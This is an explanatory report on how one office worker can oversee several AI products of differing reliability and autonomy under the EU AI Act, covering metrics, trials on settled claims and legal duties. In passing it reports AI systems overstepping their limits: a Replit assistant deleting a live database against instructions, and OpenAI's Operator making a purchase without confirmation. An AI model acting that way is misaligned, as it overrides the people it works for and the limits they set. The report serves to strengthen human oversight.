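# Human oversight of several AI products with different capabilities

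## What overseeing several AI products involves

Human oversight of AI means monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. This definition comes from *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer-science centre Schloss Dagstuhl. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. A person at work may now oversee several AI products in a morning, though oversight is usually pictured as one person watching one system. The products can differ greatly in how often they err, how much they do without being asked and how much damage a mistake does.

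The provider is the organisation that develops an AI product and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work and assigns an overseer to watch, check, correct or if necessary stop it. Under the AI Act, as Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden explains in a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, the provider works out which oversight measures the system needs and either builds them in or puts them in the instructions for use. The deployer has to find people with the competence, training and authority to carry them out. They can be outsiders or employees who use the system for their own job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the same seminar, gives the example of a radiologist who is both user and overseer. She works with a diagnostic system, overrides a wrong finding and reports the pattern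 to others. This dual role is probably normal in an office, where hardly anyone has "overseer" as a job title.

An insurance office might buy four AI products from four providers. A document sorter reads incoming post and files each item by type of claim. A claims-research assistant reads policy wordings, repair estimates, medical reports and court decisions, then writes a memo on whether the policy covers the loss. A chatbot drafts letters to claimants. A payment agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, takes an approved claim, calculates the sum due and transfers the money. The office is the deployer of all four, and one experienced claims handler oversees them alongside her own cases.

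### Approving, monitoring and auditing

The handler can approve each output before it takes effect, for example by reading a drafted letter before sending it. People in the field call this a human in the loop. She can also watch a product as it runs, with the power to halt or correct it, which they call a human on the loop. Or she can review finished work, such as last week's sorted post, by checking every item, a sample, or only the items somebody has complained about. Lauber-Rönsberg counts all of these as human involvement, but notes that the AI Act's concept is narrower and concerns oversight during use.

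*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. It uses "control" for what people or technical limits do before or during operation to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. The Dagstuhl framework uses "oversight" for both, as most people would. The distinction is still useful because a review prevents failures only if someone can then change how the product runs.

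Each form of oversight can fail in its own way. When a person's job is to approve a decision that the software has in effect already made, Manheim and Homewood see only "a veneer of human oversight". Watching a running system works if the person watching understands what they see and has time to act. Manheim and Homewood point out that nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection in real time, and that even developers often cannot foresee what a change to complex code will do.

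Auditing happens after the fact. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes real-time oversight as the most consequential kind because a person can still act before the output takes effect. If the handler audits on Friday, she can still refile a misfiled letter, but a payment sent to the wrong account may be gone. When she checks only a sample, errors outside it may also go unnoticed, and the people they hurt have no immediate redress. The EDPS therefore recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

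The handler also shares oversight with other people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from a systemic layer, in which developers and others review results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system, and from a compliance layer, which enforces legal and contractual duties. If the sorter keeps misreading one garage's new invoice form, the handler can correct each item herself, but only the people in the systemic layer can fix the cause, and they may not know about it until she tells them.

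### Capability, reliability, autonomy and harm

"Advanced" covers several properties that do not always occur together, so ranking the four products from simple to advanced is an unreliable way to decide how closely to watch each one.

A product's capability is the hardest work it can do, and its reliability is how consistently it is right on the work people actually give it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable public models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranks it second on a composite of demanding tests and finds it especially strong in science. Ten days later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is one reviewer's opinion rather than a measurement,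 but an overseer has to allow for a product being highly capable and still unreliable.

A less capable model can also have a low "hallucination rate". In Artificial Analysis' *Liquid AI*, a small model, LFM3-1.7B, scores 6 on the index where Astra scores above 60. Yet in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, its hallucination rate is 8%, among the lowest of all. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct, including partial answers and admissions of not knowing. A low rate means that when the model lacks an answer, the reader usually finds out. It does not mean the model is well informed, since a model could reach a low rate by declining nearly every question.

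Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the gap for agents. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a simulated customer-service desk and a collection of general assistant tasks, repeating every task five times. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because the team wanted a measure of consistency that does not depend on being right. An overseer can plan around a failure that happens every time. If the research assistant always misreads flood exclusions, for example, the handler learns to check those memos herself. If it errs equally often but on no particular subject, she has to suspect every memo.

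Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on customer service tasks and almost none on general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Larger models tended to do better on other measures, such as how well their stated confidence matched their results, so capability has some bearing on reliability but is a poor substitute for measuring it. These findings come from only two sets of tasks, and the newest models in the sample, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

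Autonomy is how much a product does without a person's approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision, separate from capability, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the most autonomous level, observer. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts an agent that has few tools but no supervision with a less autonomous one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. Published tests of autonomy may not help an office much because, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most rely on capability benchmarks, which do not measure how much user involvement an agent requires.

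The more autonomously an AI product acts, the more reliable it needs to be. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right, with no way to predict which one it will get wrong. It could still be helpful as an assistant, but it would not be good enough to work autonomously. An autonomous system's output takes effect without the human review that an assistant's output gets.

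The handler also has to consider how much harm an error can do. The same team computes a safety score by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches, then subtracting the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A product that commits low-severity breaches in 4% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits high-severity breaches in 1% of them, though the handler would hardly treat the two alike. The team keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic. In one catastrophic failure, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In the customer-service test, severe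 breaches were rare, and the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund, which is what an insurer would fear from a payment agent.

The products in the office differ on all four properties, and their error rates and the costs of their mistakes lie far apart.

| Product | Capability | Reliability | Autonomy | A typical bad error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document sorter | Low: recognises a form and picks a category | High on familiar forms | High: files without asking | A claim waits in the wrong queue |
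| Claims-research assistant | High: weighs policies, reports and court decisions | Uneven, with no visible sign of a bad memo | Low: writes a memo and does nothing else | The office refuses a valid claim |
| Letter-drafting chatbot | Middling: writes clear, polite prose | Good on tone, weaker on dates and sums | Low: the handler sends the letter | A letter promises cover that the policy does not give |
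| Payment agent | Modest: matches claim, payee and amount | High on routine claims | High: transfers money by itself | Money goes to the wrong account |

The most capable product in the office cannot act at all, and the one that could lose money overnight does fairly simple work.

### Why people miss errors, and what "effective" means

An overseer helps only if she notices errors, and automation bias and complacency make that harder. Automation bias means accepting an output because a machine produced it, without looking for evidence against it. Complacency means paying less attention when a system seldom fails. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. Vigilance also declines when obvious failures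 are rare, so the most reliable product in an office may be the one whose errors go unnoticed. Both tendencies are hard to detect from outside. Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, which could mean that the system was good or that the officers had stopped judging for themselves.

The EDPS considers oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, meaning that it prevents or mitigates harm, promotes fairness and makes decisions better and more accountable. Following earlier work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, it names four necessary conditions. The overseer needs the technical means to override the system, the information to judge its output, the freedom in practice to decide against it, and intentions that fit the role. Polish employment offices fell short on several of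 these between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Client advisers had the authority to overrule it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overruling.

Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they describe increasingly demanding ways to do this. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when the sorter cannot read a handwritten letter. Error detection is more demanding because the person has to spot wrong output that looks right. Synergy means correcting the wrong outputs and leaving the right ones alone, well enough that person and system do better together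 than either would alone. The handler can fall short of synergy by accepting output she should have rejected (over-reliance) or rejecting output she should have accepted (under-reliance).

Under either definition, having an overseer is not enough to show that oversight works. Both definitions are also hard to apply, because they require knowing how much harm would have occurred without the overseer. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that testing oversight against regulatory requirements remains difficult, and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough.

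### One rule, four rules or one principle

The office has to tell the handler how to oversee the four products. It could give her one rule for all of them, say that nothing takes effect until she has read it. Such a rule is easy to teach and check, but she would have to reopen every item of sorted post. The office could instead write a separate rule for each product. Those rules would fit better, but she would have to keep them apart, and a new product or a major update might require a new one. Or it could adopt a single principle, for instance that her care should match the harm an error could do and her chance of catching it, and have her apply it differently to each product. This would extend to a fifth product without redrafting, but she would have to judge the risks herself, often from what the providers choose to tell her.

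The EDPS holds that no single model of oversight suits every case and that organisations should adapt oversight to the context, the task and the risks. This is a reason not to use the same routine for every product, but it leaves open whether a rulebook should set out the oversight for each product or the person overseeing them should use their own judgment.

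## Finding out what each product can and cannot do

The claims handler needs to know where each of the four products fails before she can decide how carefully to check it. She can find out by reading the provider's instructions and technical documentation, looking for independent tests, and then trying the product on claims the office has already settled. She writes the results on one page per product. The reading takes about an afternoon. The trial takes longer, but it is the only step that involves the office's own post, policy wordings and customers.

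The page needs to record how often the product makes mistakes on each task, the conditions in which it tends to fail, what it does when it lacks the information to answer, what it has permission to do, and how and when the provider updates it. Providers seldom supply all of this, so the handler will probably have to work some of it out herself.

### What providers disclose

Article 13 of the AI Act sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the deployer once the Act's rules for such systems apply. The instructions for use must state the system's intended purpose and the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the deployer can expect. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower those levels, and any that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, they must state how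 well the system performs for particular groups of people and what input data it needs. They must also cover human oversight measures, changes the provider has planned, maintenance and software updates, and how the deployer can collect and read the system's logs.

That would fill much, but not all, of the handler's page. The provider measures accuracy on its own test data, which may be very different from an insurer's handwritten claim forms. Article 13 does not specifically require providers to report how often a system guesses when it lacks an answer, and an overall accuracy figure can hide this. Many office products will also fall outside the high-risk category. The handler can still use the list as a set of questions for all four providers, and the office can make the answers a condition of buying.

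If a product runs on a large general-purpose model, there may also be a system card, a report in which the model's developer describes how it tested the model, which dangers it looked for and what limits it found. A system card is a good place to learn about known failures, but it describes only the model, not the whole product the office has bought. The provider of the claims-research assistant has added its own instructions, search tools and documents, which the model's developer did not test.

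Documentation is thinnest for agents, where gaps probably matter most because agents act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documented 30 agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. Only four had their own system card, and for 25 the developers disclosed no internal safety test results. Missing information can be dangerous, as it was for 737 MAX pilots whom Boeing had not told about a flight-control function. The handler should therefore write "unknown" on her page rather than leave a blank.

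### Names and descriptions

Accurate information can still mislead if it dwells on a product's strengths. Singer and Jenness (2020) tested this on 90 drivers in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. All the drivers used the same Cadillac, which could steer and control its speed on certain motorways as long as the driver watched the road. Half of them received materials that called the system "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half received materials that called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. In the AutonoDrive video the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, while in the DriveAssist video she kept them on her lap near the wheel. Both versions contained the same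 basic safety information, and neither contained anything false.

All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to pay attention and be ready to take over, but they had quite different ideas of what the car would do by itself. Before driving, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in 7 of the 18 situations that called for control of speed and lane. It was also more confident in all 8 situations that threatened a collision, although the system was not designed to avoid collisions.

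The drivers then took the car along about 31 miles of motorway. In the stretches the researchers analysed, the AutonoDrive group had both hands off the wheel 88% of the time and their feet off the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 77% and 54% for the DriveAssist group. Afterwards, only 44% of the AutonoDrive group knew that the system did not respond to vehicles at the sides, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group.

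Experience narrowed the gap between the groups on collisions from eight situations to three, but only because the better-informed group, the DriveAssist drivers, became less accurate. They became more confident in five of the eight situations, while the AutonoDrive group did not change significantly. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. Half an hour of driving without problems seems to lead people to expect that none will occur.

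The experiment changed the name, the wording and the presenter's manner together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the name. It is also better evidence about drivers' beliefs than about danger. Near the halfway point, the system handed back control without warning, and 23% of AutonoDrive drivers took more than five seconds to respond, against 6% of the others. But few people in either group responded slowly, and the researchers' main comparison, which used a four-second limit, found no significant effect of branding. The peer-reviewed version, *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), concludes that accurate technical information does not guarantee understanding. Recognizing that a name exaggerates may not protect drivers much either. Afterwards, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it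 was, yet the group as a whole still overestimated it.

Singer and Jenness also cite a survey in which people were more likely to think it safe to do other things at the wheel when the system was called "Autopilot" than when it had a rival system's name. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing was misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

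Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that the company then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided the suspension. The licence proceedings ended there, but Tesla asked a court to overturn the ruling in a complaint dated 13 February 2026. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* quotes Tesla as saying that the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser.

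A regulator is unlikely to check what an insurance office's software is called, and "agent" is an especially loose term. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) collected 102 consumer products sold as AI agents and sorted them by what their marketing promised: operating other software for the user, producing things such as slides or websites, or researching a question and making recommendations. Many promised more than one. The study did not test these claims, and a product did not have to act on anything by itself to be included. So a handler who hears that the office has bought an agent does not yet know whether it can move money or only write a memo.

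The same team watched 31 people try two agents, OpenAI's Operator and a product called Manus, on jobs such as planning a holiday or making a slide deck. Most managed the tasks, which the researchers had deliberately kept simple. But what the agents could do often differed from what people expected, and the agents operated as if users already trusted them, without having given them reason to. The participants used chatbots a lot but were new to agents, like staff in an office that has just started using one. Such an office can choose its own internal names for its products. A name that states a product's limits, such as "Payment software, routine claims only", is safer than a typical marketing name.

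### What independent tests add

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". Independent tests support the claim about capability. Astra remained second overall after Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) added Google's newest model to the ranking. Someone choosing a claims-research assistant would also want to know how often the model makes things up. Artificial Analysis found that Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

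This guessing rate is the hallucination rate again, which leaves out correct answers, so the handler needs to combine it with accuracy:

share of wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

Suppose two assistants each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses at Astra's rate, it will give about 24 wrong answers and 16 partial answers or admissions of ignorance. If the second guesses at Argon's rate, it will give about 2 wrong answers and 38 partial answers or admissions of ignorance. The handler could largely rely on what the second assistant asserted, though she would have to look up a lot herself. But an assistant that guesses more often can still make fewer errors if it is accurate enough. One that is right 95% of the time and guesses on 59% of the rest makes about 3 errors in 100, while one that is right 10% of the time and guesses on 4% of the rest makes about 4.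 Real models differ in both accuracy and guessing rate, and Astra is among the most accurate on factual questions.

An overall ranking largely hides this difference. Version 5 of the index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Avoiding guesses counts for 5% of the total. If that part of the score rises in proportion to the drop in guessing, a model that cut its guessing rate from 59% to 4% would gain less than three points. An overseer would notice the change long before it had much effect on the ranking.

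The ranking also depends on which tests the index includes. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published at the end of September, reported that Argon and the earlier GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Four weeks later, on the new version of the index, Argon scored 50 and Astra 57 at the same settings. A single model's results can also vary by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which uses the research group Epoch AI's own index, ranks Astra first overall with 166 points. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Which product is "most advanced" therefore depends on the work an office has in mind.

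The handler should also check which model and setting a result belongs to. In *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, Martindale (2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's hallucination rate was lower. A higher effort setting does not always improve results. On GDP.pdf, one of the knowledge-work tests in the index, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at the setting above it. A published figure may not apply if the office's product runs on a different setting from the one tested, or if the provider switches models without telling anyone.

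Even the right figure may not apply to claims work. The guessing test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from business to the humanities, when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it. It measures what a model can recall, whereas a claims-research assistant is given the policy. That might make the assistant guess less, or it might fill a gap in the policy with something it recalls from another insurer's. The handler can try the assistant to find out which it does.

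### Trying the product on settled claims

Rabanser and colleagues list several products that seemed capable in internal assessments but then failed in use. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A trial on the office's own cases cannot rule out such failures, but it can reveal the common ones before they affect a claimant.

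The handler starts with a random sample of claims from the past year and removes the final decision from each file, because the assistant might copy it. The office's original decision may have been wrong, so a colleague who has not seen the assistant's memo decides what the right answer was. The payment agent should run on a copy of the system that cannot send money. The random sample will mostly miss some kinds of claims, such as large losses or handwritten forms, so these need a separate sample.

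Rabanser and colleagues' measures suggest further checks. They test robustness by changing something that should make no difference, such as the wording of a request, the format of a date or the order of fields in a database. They then divide the new success rate by the old one and cap the result at 1. If the assistant gets 90 of 100 memos right, but 72 after the handler rephrases her requests, its score is 0.8, and she should expect it to make more mistakes for colleagues who phrase things differently. They also simulate faults, such as a tool that does not respond. This is worth testing on the payment agent, which might pay twice if it retries after a failed connection.

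If a product states how confident it is, the handler can check its calibration and discrimination. A product is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. A score near 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination is probably more useful for deciding which memos to read closely, since a product can be well calibrated on average by reporting the same confidence for every answer.

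She can test what the assistant does when it doesn't know the answer by taking 20 files, removing the policy page that settles whether the loss is covered, and asking the assistant whether it is. The correct response is that the file doesn't contain the answer. The share of files where the assistant answers anyway is its guessing rate on the work she oversees, and the test takes less than a day.

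Then she has to decide what the results are worth. Suppose the document sorter files 100 items without a mistake. It is tempting to write "no errors" on the page, but a sorter with a small error rate could also have a clean run of 100. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

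(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. A hundred cases without an error are therefore consistent with an error rate as high as 3%, since a product with that rate would pass such a trial about one time in twenty. In an office that sorts 500 items a day, that rate could mean 15 misfiled items a day.

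After 30 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300 it could be 1%. To show with the same confidence that the payment agent errs less than once in 1,000 payments, the office would need about 3,000 payments without a mistake, which a small office may not make in a year. The office often cannot run enough tests to get the assurance it would like, which is one reason to limit what such an agent can pay without approval. If the trial turns up an error, the possible error rate is higher. With one error in 100 cases, the true rate could be nearly 5%.

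The rule assumes that the trial cases resemble the work to come, which is easy to get wrong. Results from a hundred claims made in a dry summer are weak evidence of how a product will handle flood claims in November. If only ten of the 100 items were handwritten, the upper limit on the error rate for handwriting is about 26%, even if the sorter got all ten right (3/*n* gives 30%, since the approximation is loose for small samples). Running 20 claims five times each measures consistency well but does not provide 100 independent cases. Somebody also has to recognise the errors. If the colleague who checks the memos misses the same exclusion as the assistant, the trial will not count that error.

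### One page per product

Here is how the page for the claims-research assistant might look, with invented results.

| Entry | What the handler writes | Where she got it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by task | Burst pipes: 0 wrong in 100, so up to 3%. Flood exclusions: 4 wrong in 20, so up to about 40% | Trial on settled claims |
| Known failure conditions | Scanned policies older than 2010; two policies in one file | Provider's instructions, confirmed in the trial |
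| When it does not know | Said so in 13 of 20 files with a missing page; invented an answer in 7 | Trial |
| Permissions | Reads claim files and court decisions; cannot send, pay or change anything | Office's own settings |
| Version and updates | Version and effort setting in the trial, with the date; provider promises two weeks' notice of changes | Contract |

Because of the flood entry, she reads every flood memo against the policy and can spend less time on burst pipes. Disclosing a product's error rate can also affect how jurors judge a person who relied on it.

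Keeping the page in sight is useful because people forget limits they do not run into. Singer and Jenness describe an earlier study by Beggiato and colleagues, in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The drivers tended to forget limits they had learned about in training if they never met them on the road. The handler may likewise read in March that the assistant works poorly on old scanned policies and forget this by June, when one arrives.

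The page also goes out of date when the provider changes the product. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate of OpenAI's top model had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Both numbers come from an earlier version of the test than the 59% figure. A handler who kept using the old number would have distrusted the new model too much. Updates can also make a product worse. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, scored two points higher overall than its predecessor but 14 points lower on one question-answering test, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. In a coverage memo, the missing fact could be the exclusion that decides the claim.

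After an update, the handler should therefore repeat at least part of the trial. If the provider gives no notice of updates, she can run the same 30 settled claims through the product every month. Thirty results without an error would only rule out an error rate above about 10%, so she will notice if the product has become much worse but may well miss a slight decline.

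## Working out which legal duties apply to each product

The handler's page on each product still needs an entry for the legal duties of using it. Under the AI Act, these duties depend mostly on what the product is for and hardly at all on how advanced it is. Probably none of the four products in this office is high-risk, so the Act's main rules on human oversight would not apply to anyone there. That could change if a provider advertised its product for more uses or the office found a new use for it.

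### Is the use high-risk?

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. An insurance office is unlikely to buy one. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

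Within the eight areas, only the listed uses count. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, objected that the European Commission's draft guidelines had added personal pensions to this entry, though the Act does not mention them.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, base classification on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A fairly simple model that prices health insurance is therefore high-risk, while a far more capable one that drafts letters about burst pipes is not.

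This is harder to apply to general-purpose products. If a provider presents one as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat it as intended for those uses too. Forbidding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, calls this in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and points out that many providers mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing.

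Under the draft guidelines, having a person approve everything a product produces does not keep it out of the high-risk class. Human approval does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether its use is on the list. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for systems that are already high-risk.

A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) for a system whose use is on the list. The system must do only a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. Human involvement may help a little to show that the system's own task is only preparatory. No system that profiles people can be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's health, reliability or economic situation, and Osborne Clarke notes that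 recruitment and credit systems usually do some of it. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

Two examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines resemble products in the insurance office. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt unless it labels some of them "less useful". Software that gives officials general references to the relevant law can also be exempt, unless it recommends a decision on the case. In a high-risk area, the document sorter might well be exempt, but the claims-research assistant would not be, because it advises on whether a particular policy covers a particular loss. A provider cannot gain an exemption by dividing the work among several systems. If they jointly have a material influence on a decision about an individual, the draft treats them as one system, and this includes agents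 that coordinate with each other.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intends to adopt one by the end of the year. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says there is no formal timetable, but this law firm's page still gives the original June deadline for comments, so it is probably older.

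### The four products in the insurance office

The office handles home and motor insurance claims, work that is not on the list. *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a commentary by the Irish law firm William Fry, notes that under the draft guidelines a system that assesses risk or sets prices for life or health insurance remains high-risk even if it can also help to detect fraud. None of the office's four products does this, but each could still become high-risk.

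| Product | Probably high-risk? | Why | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sorter | No | Files post by type of claim | The office uses it to share out claims according to how individual employees work |
| Claims-research assistant | No, but the least certain | Advises on claims, not on life or health premiums | The provider markets it for every kind of work, including high-risk uses |
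| Letter-drafting chatbot | No | Drafts letters that the handler sends | The office uses it to screen job applicants |
| Payment agent | No | Pays claims that somebody has already approved | The office uses it to rate customers' creditworthiness |

The research assistant would probably be high-risk if it did much the same work for a judge, because Annex III includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law. The payment agent is the most autonomous of the four in its effects and could lose the office a lot of money, but neither fact makes it high-risk. The high-risk class is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a deployer's financial losses are mostly its own concern.

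Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. If a manager at a small insurance office started using the letter-drafting chatbot to rank job applicants, the office could become responsible for technical documentation and risk management without the means to do either. The handler should list the permitted uses on the product's page and have someone check the list before a colleague tries a new use.

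Products outside the high-risk class are still subject to other laws. For instance, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That rule could apply if the payment agent began to refuse claims by itself, whether or not the AI Act classed it as high-risk.

### What the provider must build in

The office can use Articles 14 and 26 as a checklist even if they do not bind it. They could come to apply, for example if the research assistant's provider has marketed it too broadly. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the amended text. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, the provider might build in a limit above which a payment agent must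 ask for approval, and leave the deployer to require a second signature on large payments.

Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". That list does not include capability or accuracy, which Article 15 covers separately. A provider therefore cannot argue from a high test score alone that its system needs little oversight.

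Accuracy matters indirectly, because the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a system that errs less often will usually make harm less probable. But a very accurate system may still need close oversight because its rare errors are severe, or because it acts before anyone can check. Article 14(3) gives no formula for weighing the three factors. It applies to each system separately and has no rule for a person who oversees several.

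Article 14(4) requires the provider to give the overseer five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice unexpected behavior. For the research assistant, that would include knowing that it often gets flood exclusions wrong. She must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is a particular concern under the Act when a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. She must be able to interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a stated confidence of 80% refers to the whole memo or only its last paragraph.

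The other two abilities let her act on what she notices. She must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must also be able to intervene in its operation or stop it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

How much each ability matters depends on the product, so one article can require quite different arrangements for two products that the same handler oversees. A stop button adds little to the research assistant, because the handler can ignore a memo. It is essential for the payment agent, where a safe state would have to mean that no payment is half finished and none goes out twice when the agent restarts. The handler also needs to be able to intervene before a transfer goes out.

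Some regulators favour a stricter and more uniform approach. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) generally recommends human approval of each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. It discourages review after the fact because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. But it also acknowledges that a person often cannot intervene in every action when volumes are high. The word "commensurate" in the AI Act would also seem unnecessary if every high-risk system needed the same treatment.

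In one case, the Act sets how many people must check a system's output. When a remote biometric system identifies somebody, for instance from camera footage, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

### What the deployer must do

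The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The office would have to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It could give all four products to one handler, because Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. But she would need to be competent to oversee each of them. If all four were high-risk and she had only enough time to oversee two, the office would probably not be giving her the necessary support.

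The office would also have to do the following:

- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
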